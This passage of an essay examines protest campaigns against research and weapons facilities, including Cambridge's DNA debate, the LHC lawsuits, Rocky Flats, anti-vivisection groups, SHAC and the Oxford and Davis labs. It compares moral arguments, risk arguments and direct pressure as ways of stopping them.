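In March 1977, a month after the Cambridge vote, the National Academy of Sciences held a three-day forum in Washington on recombinant DNA. Deric reported in *Forum on DNA Research Starts Today* that Harvard professors would appear on both sides. The organisers had also invited philosophers, so the programme was not entirely technical.

Jeremy Rifkin, an activist just starting out as a critic of biotechnology, interrupted the meeting and forced the organisers to hear him. Protesters stood in front of a panel that included Donald Fredrickson, the director of the National Institutes of Health, with a banner quoting Adolf Hitler that read "We will create the perfect race." The National Library of Medicine holds a photograph of the protest, *Protestors and their banner at the March 1977 National Academy of Sciences* (1977).

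Rifkin's group thought altering life was itself the issue. Critics of this kind asked whether an organism has an essential nature that people should not violate. The protest counts as a moral objection under the safety test, even though its banner pointed to a future use of the technique and so might seem to warn of use risk. A programme to breed a perfect race would be abhorrent even if every child were healthy and no bacterium ever escaped.

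No ordinance followed from their protest. Ethical questions got an official hearing later, after Jewish, Catholic and Protestant associations wrote to the president in July 1980. At the urging of the president's science adviser, the President's Commission for the Study of Ethical Problems in Medicine studied the genetic engineering of human beings, a subject outside its legislative mandate, and published its report, *Splicing Life*, in 1982. Cambridge had created a review board to advise its health commissioner six weeks after a first hearing, whereas the moral question went unheard until religious groups raised it and someone found a body to consider it, and that body could only publish its views.

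### What the question of safety left out

Some scholars see the problem in how easily governments handle danger. In *CRISPR Democracy*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Benjamin Hurlbut, Krishanu Saha and Sheila Jasanoff argue that Asilomar let scientists decide which kinds of regulation society could consider. They write that the process begins when "questions are narrowed to the risks that scientists know best". Asilomar's organisers had left biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda, an omission that Sheldon Krimsky examined in his social history *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). On this view, scientists conceded that they might have to restrain themselves to protect public health, and in return kept the right to pursue everything else.

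Sullivan's instructions to the Cambridge board followed the same pattern. He asked about public health, but not whether the city wanted the research, who would profit from it, or whether anyone should make new kinds of organism. Science for the People had wanted a national moratorium that also covered military and industrial work. It wanted the moratorium to last until the country had democratic procedures for deciding such questions, a new assessment of the risks, and techniques that created no new microorganisms, whereas the ordinance dealt mainly with the risks.

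The historian Susan Wright (2016) argues in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* that controls on genetic engineering in the United States and Britain rose and fell because of social interests, notably those of national governments, and not because anyone had resolved the technical problems. If so, a campaign that limits itself to risk may give up its moral and political arguments to debate evidence, and still lose to people with more power.

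Experts also have their own interests. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) pointed out that some scientists' careers depended on exploiting discoveries quickly, which brought publications, appointments and eventually entry to business and government circles. An honest scientist with those incentives can still underestimate a danger. *Barriers to inclusive deliberation and democratic governance of genetic technologies* (Taylor and Dewsbury, 2019) traced Asilomar's influence in discussions of the gene-editing technique CRISPR, where established definitions of risk still hinder public participation.

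Defenders of the narrower question of safety can reply that it produced enforceable rules. An inspector can find a missing safety manual, an uncertified strain of bacteria or a rat in the laboratory, but can't measure damage to an organism's integrity. The focus on safety also left room for ordinary citizens, and a nun and an engineer helped write the rules. A thesis on the controversy, *The recombinant DNA case*, describes this kind of local participation as a workable way to make policy, although local laws could not cover the global consequences of the research.

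This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Cambridge achieved nothing, but it doesn't address the complaint about the questions the city never asked. Those questions may be harder to raise once a laboratory is operating lawfully. Rules based on danger also tend to last only as long as officials think the danger does. The Cambridge City Council tied its ordinance to the federal guidelines "or any amendment thereof". If federal officials decided that a type of experiment needed less containment, Cambridge scientists could follow the looser standard as soon as the local committee approved. Someone who objected to altering life would have had no reason to drop that objection when the guidelines changed.

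### Suing the Large Hadron Collider

CERN, a European physics laboratory, built the Large Hadron Collider under the French-Swiss border to smash protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. In 2008 a handful of people went to court because they thought the collisions might destroy the Earth. Two of them, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, told a court in Hawaii that the machine might create a black hole that swallowed the planet, a "strangelet" that converted all ordinary matter into more of itself, or a magnetic particle that set off another runaway reaction.

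Physicists had an unusually good reply, which Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) set out in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*. Cosmic rays are particles that strike the Earth from space, and some have far more energy than anything at CERN. A cosmic-ray proton needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to hit a stationary proton as hard as two of the collider's protons hit each other head-on. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ rays with at least that energy reach each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, so roughly 250,000 arrive each second, and more than 3 × 10²² have arrived since the planet formed. CERN expected about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of the collider's two largest detectors over their lifetime. Cosmic rays have therefore already caused about a hundred thousand times as many collisions of at least this energy on Earth as CERN expected in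 the whole experiment.

The argument has a gap, because anything a cosmic ray creates will keep moving fast and may fly through the planet, whereas a head-on collision could leave a black hole moving slowly enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues replied that black holes with an electric charge would have stopped inside the Earth anyway. Neutral ones might have passed through, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them, and such stars still exist. Physicists also expected any tiny black hole to evaporate almost at once, though nobody had directly observed the radiation that would cause this.

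CERN's management commissioned the review, and four of the five people who wrote it worked in CERN's theory division. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson considers such conflicts of interest inescapable, observing that every potential expert witness had a personal stake, either in a scientific career or in not being killed by a black hole. The cosmic-ray argument is less open to suspicion of bias than most, because its evidence is the continued existence of the stars and planets.

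A German woman living in Zurich took her case as far as the German Federal Constitutional Court (2010). She wanted Germany, as a member of CERN, to press for a limit on the collider's energy, rather than its closure, until someone had disproved the danger by experiment. The judges accepted much of her reasoning in principle. They held that the state must act at a lower probability when the possible harm is greater, and that the risk of a scientific project causing an apocalypse must be practically excluded. But they held that she still had to explain coherently how the disaster could happen, however large it might be. She had relied partly on ideas that nobody had published or worked out, and challenging the government to refute her was not enough to support her claim. The judges reasoned that otherwise anyone could stop any experiment by inventing a catastrophe.

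The court added that scientists overwhelmingly saw no danger in the experiments, according to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). In a later German case, judges in North Rhine-Westphalia relied on CERN's 2003 and 2008 safety reports and called a hazard impossible, as Live Science reported in *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*.

American judges did not rule on the physics. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the suit because the United States was too little involved for American environmental law to apply. It had paid less than a tenth of the construction cost and had no vote at CERN. She acknowledged a "disagreement among scientists" that concerned more people than physicists, and suggested pursuing it through the political process. The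 U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). It found that a "speculative fear of future harm" gave Wagner no standing to sue, and that a ruling against the American government would not have stopped CERN. A Swiss court had already dismissed another suit because CERN had immunity there, and the European Court of Human Rights sent a short email refusing to intervene, without giving reasons.

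The German cases show the main weakness of relying on danger alone, because the plaintiff had no other ground for her objection once the judges accepted the physicists' account. The other cases show how hard it can be to get a hearing at all. None of the cases shows how a popular campaign would have done, because the plaintiffs had no mass movement behind them and very little scientific support.

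### Strong and weak warnings

Credible disagreement among experts probably helps a warning most. In Cambridge, Harvard's biologists disagreed, and Sullivan cited this as his reason for putting citizens in charge. According to the German Federal Constitutional Court, even the minority of scientists in the collider dispute who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had disproved their models, and most of those who had studied the question thought the models had already been refuted. The court contrasted this with its earlier nuclear power cases, in which everyone agreed that the radioactivity was deadly and argued only about whether engineers could control it.

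It also helps if a campaign can say who is in danger. Johnson describes a 1946 case in which a Kentucky railway tried to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine, fearing a landslide onto the track. Equal numbers of experts testified on each side, and the trial judge thought a fatal slide would take an unlikely coincidence. The appeal court sided with the railway because trains carried passengers on the line, and wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Residents near a proposed laboratory are in a similar position to the passengers, and opponents of later biolabs in Boston and in Davis, California, could argue this. A threat to the whole Earth endangers far more people, but it gives no particular town or court an obvious responsibility for them.

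A past accident makes a danger easier to believe, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. But the campaign in Cambridge succeeded without one, and an accident doesn't guarantee success. In 1892 a New York court refused to stop blasting that had already done considerable damage to a neighbour's property, partly because a ban on blasting would have ended public improvements. Years of safe operation make warnings harder to believe, as with the collider, which has run at high energy since 2010 without harming anyone. A laboratory can build up the same kind of record while its risk of a rare accident stays the same.

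People who warn of catastrophe are in the hardest position because they can't wait for an accident to prove them right. The German judges' rule lets them act on a low probability of disaster, but they must first explain how it could happen, and the explanation must withstand expert criticism. The Harvard biologists' doubts might have met that standard, but Vellucci's "Frankenstein" warning would not have.

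## The case for using both arguments together

Many campaigners both condemn research as wrong and warn that it is dangerous. They hope the condemnation will keep activists motivated and the warning will win over neighbours and officials who don't share their ethics. A campaigner might say, for example, that the work is wrong and could also make the listener's children ill.

Sociologists call this kind of link "frame bridging". Snow, Burke Rochford and colleagues, who had studied two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood movements, introduced the term in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (1986). Benford and Snow define it as linking frames whose ideas are compatible but that are not yet connected in practice. West German activists, for example, linked their campaign against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund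 to the causes of peace, ecology, women's, neighbourhood and labour groups. Benford and Snow suspect that bridging is among the most common framing strategies, but they found little systematic research on it.

A drawback of using both arguments is that people who join for different reasons want different things. Closing a bomb plant would satisfy a neighbour who feared its plutonium, but not a pacifist. While the plant is open, they have to agree on what to demand.

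The campaign against Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant in Colorado, shows the benefits and drawbacks of combining the two arguments. Protesters there made both moral and risk-based arguments for nearly twenty years, and the plant stopped making bombs.

### A factory upwind of Denver

Rocky Flats, 16 miles northwest of downtown Denver, was mainly a factory. From 1952 to 1989 its workers shaped plutonium into pits, the cores that set off nuclear warheads. The site had some development laboratories, but scientists at Livermore and Los Alamos designed the weapons. This limits the comparison with campaigns against research, because a bomb factory produces contaminated waste by the tonne and has no work once the government cancels its orders.

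Two long accounts of the Rocky Flats plant come from opposing sides. *Plutonium and People Don't Mix* (Moore, 2017) is by a former university teacher who gave up his career to join the protests. The Department of Energy's *Rocky Flats History* gives the owner's account and usually reports smaller crowds at the protests.

Protesters raised moral objections early on. In 1970, according to the Department of Energy, members of the Boulder Workshop in Nonviolence walked from the county courthouse to the plant to protest "the many institutions of society which serve death and destroy life".

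News of the contamination was just coming out. After a plutonium fire at the plant in 1969, independent scientists found plutonium in nearby neighbourhoods. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then owned the site, had denied that any had escaped. According to Rocky Flats Nuclear Guardianship, an activist project started in 2010, the commission now admitted it and also disclosed a 1957 fire and years of leaks from waste drums. In 1973 a state official found tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in the reservoir that supplied Broomfield's drinking water. Lloyd Mixon, a farmer, took Scooter, a pig with no hind feet, to a meeting of the task force that Governor Richard Lamm and Congressman Tim Wirth had set up to investigate the plant.

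The task force concluded in 1975 that nobody should have built Rocky Flats so close to a city. It wanted the plant closed and its work moved elsewhere. That would have answered the neighbours' complaint completely and left the country with exactly as many bombs. (A later study estimated that the move would cost $2.06 billion and take 10 to 15 years.)

In 1974 the Denver office of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, hired Judy Danielson and Pam Solo to share one job organising against Rocky Flats. They were the first paid organisers, and Moore says 50 to 60 groups eventually joined the campaign.

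### "Local Hazard, Global Threat"

In 1977 activists published a citizens' handbook on the Rocky Flats plant called *Local Hazard, Global Threat*. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker group, reused the title as a heading in a brochure from about 1981, *Rocky Flats/Nuclear Weapons Facilities Project*, produced with another pacifist group, the Fellowship of Reconciliation. The brochure lists accidents, routine releases of radioactive material and high cancer rates downwind. The groups demanded the plant's closure, its conversion to peaceful work, and a freeze on the production and deployment of all new nuclear weapons.

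The pacifists said openly that they talked so much about radiation because they were "building a constituency for disarmament". Nuclear war was an abstraction to most Americans, but the pacifists thought that people who lived near weapons facilities already knew the arms race as "something concrete and close to home". In Broomfield, for example, radioactive contamination had reached the tap water.

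Taken literally, though, the title joins two dangers rather than a danger and a moral objection. They are the accident risk from plutonium in the soil and the risk of weapons being used in nuclear war. Someone who believed that nuclear weapons prevented war could accept every claim about the local hazard and still reject the global threat. The brochure also includes a charge of recklessness, quoting Congresswoman Pat Schroeder, who asked of the nuclear programme "who was protected and at whose expense?"

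The moral objection was clearest among people who broke the law. Moore sums up their message as obedience to a higher law, such as the commandment against killing. In 1982 two nuns got into the plant with counterfeit badges and raised a flag that read "Death Factory". Safety measures such as filters or a containment building would not have satisfied them.

Conversion was the demand that could unite all these people. If the plant made something harmless, the neighbours would face no new plutonium releases, the pacifists would be rid of a bomb factory, and the workers would keep their jobs. Campaigners printed T-shirts that showed a bomb turning into a train.

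### The night on the tracks

The coalition had its worst quarrel almost as soon as it became famous. On the last weekend of April 1978, the Quakers and their allies held a rally for conversion, which drew about 5,000 people by Moore's count and 3,500 by the Department of Energy's. Some of them planned to spend one night afterwards on the railway line into the plant. The organisers called this a symbolic blockade and had cleared it with the management and the police, who agreed not to arrest anyone. They had also explained it to the leaders of the production workers' union, to assure the workers that nobody was trying to take their jobs.

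On Sunday morning 35 people refused to leave, including Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, the government's secret history of the Vietnam War. The group named itself the Rocky Flats Truth Force and was soon in a shouting match with the organisers. As police removed people from the tracks, others took their places. The blockade continued into 1979 and brought the campaign international attention.

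It also alienated the workers, who felt betrayed. Moore, who later sat on the tracks himself, thinks this ended any chance of an alliance with them. At the Fernald and Mound weapons plants in Ohio, by contrast, activists worked closely with employees on health and environmental issues.

Both sides condemned the bomb, but they disagreed about how to act. The argument about plutonium's dangers and the moral argument against the bomb seem to have led them toward different approaches. Conversion needed patience and the union's goodwill, whereas someone who thinks a train is carrying parts for mass murder will find it hard to leave the tracks at the planned time.

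Moore's own history is some of the best evidence for combining the arguments. He had been warning his students about nuclear war for years, but had never heard of Rocky Flats before he moved to Colorado. The blockaders caught his attention because they were nonviolent and he saw the plant's product as extreme violence. He joined them for moral reasons, learned much about the local contamination only afterwards, and then spent fifteen years on bodies that oversaw or advised on the clean-up. He is only one person, though, and was unusually persistent.

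The 1979 rally combined the arguments more cheerfully. Protesters released more than 2,000 helium balloons with tags asking finders to post them back to Denver, and some came back from as far away as Illinois and Indiana. The balloons showed where the wind blew, but not how much plutonium it carried. That August, the Department of Energy counted 16,000 people at a rally in favour of nuclear power at the plant's boundary, compared with 9,000 to 10,000 at the protest in April.

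### Holding hands on contaminated ground

On 15 October 1983 the campaign tried to surround the plant with people holding hands. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Then* puts the number at 17,000 along a 17-mile perimeter, and Moore gives the same figure. The Department of Energy counted 12,000 and noted that they did not quite close the circle. There were no speeches or arrests, and Moore remembers it as the most beautiful demonstration at the site.

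Edward Martell, the radiochemist who in 1970 had alerted the public to plutonium beyond the fence, was horrified that the campaign's organisers were inviting children and women of childbearing age to stand where it had settled. If the warnings were right, the event should have been held elsewhere. Benford and Snow expect this kind of inconsistency to damage a campaign's credibility. Standing at the gates of a bomb factory made sense for pacifists, but much less for people who had come because of the contaminated dust.

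The claims of danger also drew challenges that the moral claims did not. Carl Johnson, the county's health director, reported 16 per cent more cancer in the most contaminated area near the plant than in uncontaminated parts of the region. Kenneth Crump, whom the Department of Energy paid to re-examine the question, got the same result from the same data but attributed it to city living. A later state-run study, which the department also funded, concluded that the risks to the public were too small to justify further research. Moore disputes both findings at length.

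Even so, Johnson's evidence had an effect that no blockade matched in those years. In 1975 he and two colleagues sampled only the dust fine enough to breathe, and found on average 44 times as much plutonium as the state had measured in whole soil at the same places. The county commissioners then vetoed a housing development on the land, which they could do without taking a position on nuclear deterrence.

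### Who closed the plant?

The Department of Energy was already thinking of leaving Rocky Flats. In 1988 it published a report that recommended phasing out plutonium work there over the next 20 years.

On 6 June 1989 about 80 agents from the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant. Their warrant covered suspected environmental crimes, including violations of hazardous waste and clean water laws. Making nuclear weapons was legal, so moral objections to it could not have justified a search warrant. The environmental case had also been building inside the government, where a senior Department of Energy official wrote in 1986 that some of the plant's waste facilities were "patently 'illegal'".

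Later that year the department suspended plutonium production because of safety violations, supposedly for a time. Several obstacles then kept the plant from restarting:

- Idaho's governor refused to accept any more of its plutonium waste, and Colorado's governor, Roy Romer, held the department to a limit on how much it could store on site.
- In 1990 Congress voted against paying to rebuild one of the plutonium buildings.
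- In January 1992 President George H. W. Bush cancelled the W88 warhead. The energy secretary had said that making its triggers was virtually the only thing left for Rocky Flats to do.

Two months later Rockwell, the company that had run the plant, agreed to plead guilty to environmental crimes and pay $18.5 million. In 1993 the government declared the production mission over.

The argument from danger explains the suspension better than the moral argument does, and the end of the Cold War probably did most to make it permanent. No official decision in this sequence clearly followed from the claim that nuclear weapons are wrong. Protest of either kind may have had little to do with the raid, since investigators and regulators had their own reasons to look at the waste.

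But at Rocky Flats, people who opposed the bomb did much of the work on contamination. A pacifist Quaker organisation paid the first organisers. In 1987 Jan Vittum, one of its volunteers, brought together five scientists to argue in public against a plan to burn plutonium waste in a new incinerator, and by the end of the year the Department of Energy appeared to have dropped the plan. A campaign made up only of worried neighbours might have found other people to do this work.

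Bridging then set the pacifists back. The Department of Energy planned to move some of the plant's production work to Kansas City, and the country kept its nuclear weapons. The local argument continued, but it shifted to plutonium in the soil. Officials first proposed to leave up to 651 picocuries of plutonium (a measure of its radioactivity) in each gram of soil. After years of complaints, they cut the limit to 50 for the top three feet. The department counted about 200 protesters at a 1998 gathering to commemorate the blockade. The end of the Cold War had shrunk the peace movement everywhere, so it would be unfair to blame bridging alone.

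### Quarrels in Austin

Robert Benford had studied similar tensions while the movement was still large. His 1993 paper examined disputes among nuclear disarmament groups in Austin, Texas. As Benford and Snow summarise it, activists there argued over both the diagnosis and the remedy. Benford called these frame disputes because they were about reality as it was or might become. Activists also argued about how to present reality to mobilise the most people, which he called frame resonance disputes.

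At Rocky Flats, activists who disagreed about whether plutonium or militarism was the real problem would be having a frame dispute. Two pacifists who agreed that it was militarism could still have a resonance dispute about whether to mention plutonium in their leaflet. A bridged campaign invites both kinds of dispute. Benford and Snow also report that when movements stretch their frames to attract new supporters, members fight more over ideological purity, efficiency and turf.

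Benford found these disputes throughout the Austin movement. They shaped how groups organised, dealt with one another and saw themselves. He concluded that the disputes both harmed and helped the movement, so a split does not prove that a coalition has failed. The American campaign against the death penalty, for example, divided into abolitionists and lawyers who try to save one client at a time, and each wing recognises that it needs the other.

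Losing people's interest after an early win may be a greater danger to a movement than quarrelling. In The Texas Observer (1982), David Edwards, a professor of government in Austin, expected that if the campaign for a nuclear freeze won, people would say "Well, we took care of that" and turn to something else, even though tens of thousands of warheads would remain. He wanted to propose the next steps before the freeze was won.

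### Cruelty, danger and waste

Opponents of animal experiments have gone further than bridging. Kunkel (1999), in *Animal Welfare and Human Benefit*, examined the newsletters, leaflets and websites of American anti-vivisection groups between 1990 and 1996, books the groups recommended, and interviews and observations from two conferences. The groups' first argument was cruelty, often illustrated with photographs of monkeys, dogs and cats with equipment fixed to their heads. They then added two reasons unrelated to the animals.

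One argument the groups made was that animal testing endangers people, because animals' bodies differ so much from ours that the results mislead doctors. The American Anti-Vivisection Society blamed such testing for the birth defects caused by the drug thalidomide, and another group circulated a list of 28 drugs that had seemed safe in animals but killed or injured people. This is a use risk, meaning that it comes from relying on the test results, so running the laboratory better would not remove it.

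United Action for Animals also argued that experiments wasted money, and printed one-line summaries of them with their costs. According to one entry, an $847,000 experiment found that dogs with narcolepsy, a disease that causes uncontrollable sleep, were drowsier than normal dogs.

Kunkel uses the term rationale expansion for adding new reasons to pursue the same goal. He thinks groups need it when they attack a practice that most people accept. Many people will accept a rat's suffering for the sake of a cure, and a campaign that can't change that preference can still try to persuade them that the research won't produce one. He presents the new reasons as a response to the weakness of the cruelty charge, though Henry Spira's pickets were already complaining about taxes outside the American Museum of Natural History in 1976.

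Kunkel says plainly that his data cannot show whether the strategy worked. He studied what the groups published, not what readers made of it.

The White Coat Waste Project, a newer American group, has put the complaint about waste into its name. Voters who want the government to spend less can support that complaint without having any view about animals, so it can reach people who would not be moved by a photograph of a caged monkey. But it does not apply to drug companies that pay for their own tests, so it does not help the animals in their laboratories.

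### Looking opportunistic

Kunkel describes anti-vivisection groups as seeking "backdoor support", and the groups' opponents could make the same point more harshly. If a group would oppose animal experiments even if they cured cancer at little cost, the bad science and wasted money described in its leaflets are not its real reasons for objecting. A listener who notices this may also stop trusting the group's evidence.

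The suspicion is fair in some cases. One organisation in Kunkel's study held animal experiments "directly responsible" for the growth of cancer, heart disease, diabetes and many other illnesses. Such a wild claim risks discrediting more careful critics of animal testing. The two arguments can also seem to contradict each other. Peter Singer's case against psychologists was that they study animals because animals resemble us. A campaigner who uses this argument and also says that animals are too different from us to be worth studying needs to explain that a dog can feel pain as we do and still react differently to a drug.

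Having two reasons is not dishonest in itself, however. The Quakers in Denver probably saw the neighbours' fear of radiation as more than a useful talking point. In 1980 they helped to convene hearings in Washington at which uranium miners, veterans of bomb tests and the widows of nuclear workers testified, and afterwards they campaigned for compensation. Benford and Snow found little research on how much inconsistency reduces support for a movement, so nobody can say how many people a mixed message puts off.

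Whether mixing arguments blurs a campaign's demand depends more on what the demand is than on how many arguments support it. Spira's supporters could be angry about cats, sex research or taxes and still all want the museum to close one laboratory. For a while, conversion was a similar shared demand for protesters with different concerns at Rocky Flats.

The campaign was less careful after the raid. Activists urged Governor Romer to call for a halt to production until someone could show that the plant was safe. He declined, and Moore went on a water-only fast on the lawn of the State Capitol. Moore believes that nuclear weapons are immoral and that the world must abolish them. If Romer had agreed and inspectors had then declared the plant safe, the protesters would have had to explain why they still wanted it closed.

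## The case that pressure matters more than framing

The governors, members of Congress and president who kept Rocky Flats closed all had their own reasons. Sceptics about framing expect the same of decision-makers in most campaigns. They think a laboratory gives way when it runs short of money, hits a legal obstacle or lacks powerful allies, and that protesters then credit whatever argument they were making. In their view, managers will stop if carrying on becomes harder than stopping, even if nobody persuades them that their work is wrong or dangerous.

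Scholars of protest have a broader theory of this kind, called political opportunity, which holds that a movement's chances depend largely on outside conditions, such as whether officials listen to outsiders, whether the movement has allies in power, and how far the state will go to suppress it. In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. He traced differences in their tactics and results to how open each political system was and how well each government could carry out its policies. One weakness of the theory is that scholars can call almost any favourable circumstance an opportunity once a campaign has won. A fairer test is to compare campaigns that made much the same case but ended differently.

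### Huntingdon Life Sciences

The strongest example of pressure without persuasion is the British campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences, which in 1999 was the largest contract animal-testing company in the world. Animal rights activists had already closed several smaller businesses, including a beagle kennel and a cat farm, and they founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) to close Huntingdon too. Their objection was moral, and no reform of the company would have satisfied them.

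Ellefsen and Busher (2020), in *The Dynamics of Restraint in the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Campaign*, interviewed twenty of the campaign's organisers, most of whom had been to prison for their activism. The activists demonstrated at Huntingdon's sites and put pressure on its shareholders, customers and suppliers, and later on the firms that did business with those companies. More than 250 companies cut ties with Huntingdon. A company that held Huntingdon's shares or sold it a service could leave without deciding whether animal experiments were right.

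One former activist recalled that about ten people disrupted a champagne reception for investors in London. The next day he read witnesses' terrified accounts in the *Financial Times*. By his account, the company hosting the reception then dropped Huntingdon, but he describes no one changing their mind about animals.

Fear was part of the pressure. Much of the protest was lawful, but some activists threatened people and damaged property, and a few committed assaults. One extremist statement said that animal research workers who had quit "did not leave because they suddenly grew a conscience" but because of constant harassment. The Research Defence Society, which campaigned for animal research, collected the statement, and Times Higher Education printed it in *Cash to combat intimidation* (2005). These workers left out of fear, so their resignations aren't defections.

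By early 2001 Huntingdon was close to collapse. An American investment firm backed it in January. In July, when the company was reportedly hours from bankruptcy, the British government changed regulations so that the Bank of England could rescue it. SHAC's case against animal testing did not change between June and August, but the campaign never came so close to winning again.

Some activists became more violent after the rescue, and the state gave police and prosecutors wider powers. In May 2007 about 700 officers raided 32 addresses in Britain, the Netherlands and Belgium, and arrested SHAC's founders and 27 other people. Prosecutors charged 15 of those arrested with conspiracy to blackmail. SHAC had not closed the company when it announced its end in 2014, citing government repression.

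The rescue is good evidence that money and state support mattered more than the argument. But lawful and unlawful pressure occurred at the same time, so nobody can say how many of the 250 companies would have left without the threats.

The campaign's last years also suggest that leverage is hard to sustain without public sympathy. By then, the wider, non-violent animal rights movement was heavily criticising SHAC. In 2004 other activists had committed a notorious crime against the family that owned a guinea-pig farm. The owners eventually gave in, but the public also condemned SHAC, although the crime was not part of its campaign. Many of the activists whom Ellefsen and Busher interviewed had come to think they had neglected public support. "You now need the public opinion behind you," one said, "if you want to achieve something."

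### Cambridge and Oxford

The University of Cambridge planned to build Europe's largest primate research laboratory. It would have held about 100 animals, and some of the experiments would have involved brain surgery. A group called Stop Primate Experiments at Cambridge wanted the university to abandon the project.

South Cambridgeshire District Council twice refused planning permission for the university's laboratory, according to The Independent. Huntingdon Life Sciences had premises on the same road, and the protests there worried the police. The Independent's *A simple planning issue, or a turning point* reported that a police chief inspector told a public inquiry to expect mass protests, and that his best suggestion was for the university to dig a huge trench around the site. Officials could therefore oppose the laboratory as a burden on the police without deciding whether experiments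 on monkeys were wrong. The inspector who ran the inquiry also recommended refusal. In November 2003 the deputy prime minister, John Prescott, overruled that recommendation because he saw a "national need" for the laboratory, the BBC reported.

Two months later the university abandoned the project anyway. The estimated cost had risen from £24 million to £32 million, and Cambridge expected a £19 million deficit over two years. The university's Council called the financial risk unacceptable in the Cambridge University Reporter's *Primate Research Facility at 307 Huntingdon Road* (2004) and blamed it largely on planning delays, to which protesters had contributed. An earlier Reporter notice, *Primate research facility at 307 Huntingdon Road* (2003), had attributed the rising costs to inflation and new regulations.

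*Cambridge scraps plan for primate experiment centre* (Arthur, 2004) quotes Tony Minson, a pro-vice-chancellor, as saying that the protesters "have won no arguments". Campaigners suspected that the university was using its finances as an excuse, and when it first admitted that it might not find the money, Andrew Tyler of Animal Aid called this a face-saving measure. If Minson was right, the protesters got what they demanded without persuading anyone at the university, which fits the view that pressure matters more than framing.

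Activists then turned to the University of Oxford, where builders had started work on an animal laboratory at the end of 2003. The founders of a new group, SPEAK, wrote that it was the Cambridge campaign remodelled. They demanded that Oxford stop building, and promised on their website to defeat Oxford as they had defeated "the Government and Cambridge University".

On 19 July 2004 Oxford's main contractor, several other builders and the main concrete supplier resigned. Activists had threatened them and damaged their property, according to the High Court's judgment in *University of Oxford & Ors v Broughton & Ors* (2004). Mr Justice Grigson restricted the protests and remarked that it was hard to avoid concluding that "it is the unlawful means which are effective". He was deciding whether the builders needed protection until a trial, and had not compared the campaign's methods systematically.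 But Oxford had kept building through months of lawful demonstrations at which SPEAK made its moral case, until its contractors left.

The government had offered planning permission and public support at Cambridge, and at Oxford it also paid. Times Higher Education's *Sainsbury told to protect labs* (2004) reported that, after the Cambridge defeat, members of Parliament had pressed the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, to help with universities' security bills. A year later he said that the government would help with Oxford's extra costs, but refused to say by how much. In Times Higher Education's *Public cash to secure future of animal labs* (2006), unnamed insiders put the commitment at up to £100 million, about five times the building's original estimate. The trade magazine Building understood that a replacement contractor had taken the job for a higher price and a promise of future work.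 In 2005 Parliament also passed a law with clauses aimed at animal rights extremism.

Pincock (2005) reported in *Oxford resumes building animal lab* that builders returned to the site in November 2005 after a 16-month gap. The court order kept certain people and groups at least 50 yards from the site, except at one demonstration a week. The first mice moved in three years after the builders returned. Laursen reported in *Oxford Cagey About New Animal Labs* that Oxford did not disclose the final cost. The campaign had delayed the project by nearly two years.

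Supporters of animal research also credited their own message. In early 2006 a 16-year-old, Laurie Pycroft, started the Pro-Test movement to defend the laboratory, and hundreds of students and scientists had to decide whether to march openly. Tom Holder, one of its organisers, told Times Higher Education (*Why animal researchers are ending their silence*, 2014) that the rallies helped to convince the government and police to take extremism seriously. But by the time of the rallies, the builders had returned and the new law had passed.

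The two universities faced many of the same activists and the same moral objection, so the government's money is the most obvious explanation for the different results. But the laboratories also differed, because Cambridge's was for primates. According to the University of Oxford's *Biomedical research at Oxford University enters new era*, 98 per cent of the animals in Oxford's would be rodents and less than half of one per cent primates, and the building replaced older ones scattered around the science departments. Colin Blakemore, who ran the Medical Research Council, thought Cambridge's isolated site was a mistake from the start. He told Fazackerley (2004), in *Primate centre 'was set to fail'*, that activists would always have portrayed it as a "windowless temple of animal torture". Someone who thinks framing matters could argue that the moral objection was easier to make against Cambridge.

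The campaigns also affected each other. A senior source at Oxford said everyone saw its laboratory as a test of the government's resolve. This was partly because Cambridge had already retreated. Political opportunity can shrink after a victory because the next target's allies are prepared.

### Davis and Boston

After someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American media companies in 2001, the federal government wanted more laboratories for research on the deadliest germs. In October 2002 one branch of the National Institutes of Health, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), invited proposals for laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest level of containment. At least seven institutions applied, including the University of California, Davis, and Boston University.

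Opponents in Davis did not want such a laboratory in their town. One resident told the Los Angeles Times that accidents happen and that an escaped disease "could be absolutely catastrophic" (*Biolab Proposal Splits City, Campus*, 2003). Others feared that the government would use the laboratory for classified weapons research, which they thought a public university should not host. People were also suspicious because the university had waited three months after preparing its proposal to tell the public the details.

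Then a monkey escaped from the university's primate centre, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Missing monkey in midst of debate over proposed biohazard lab*. The mayor, Susie Boyd, withdrew her support for the laboratory because the plan had divided the town. The city council voted unanimously against the project and wrote to the National Institutes of Health that it would "remain an unwelcome project". The university began looking for sites elsewhere, but the funder would not support a laboratory off campus.

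On 30 September 2003, NIAID gave grants of about $120 million each to Boston University and the University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston. The Davis proposal had failed after a campaign of less than a year. Gregory (2003) credited the residents in her headline, *Davis Bio-Lab Falls to Community Protest*.

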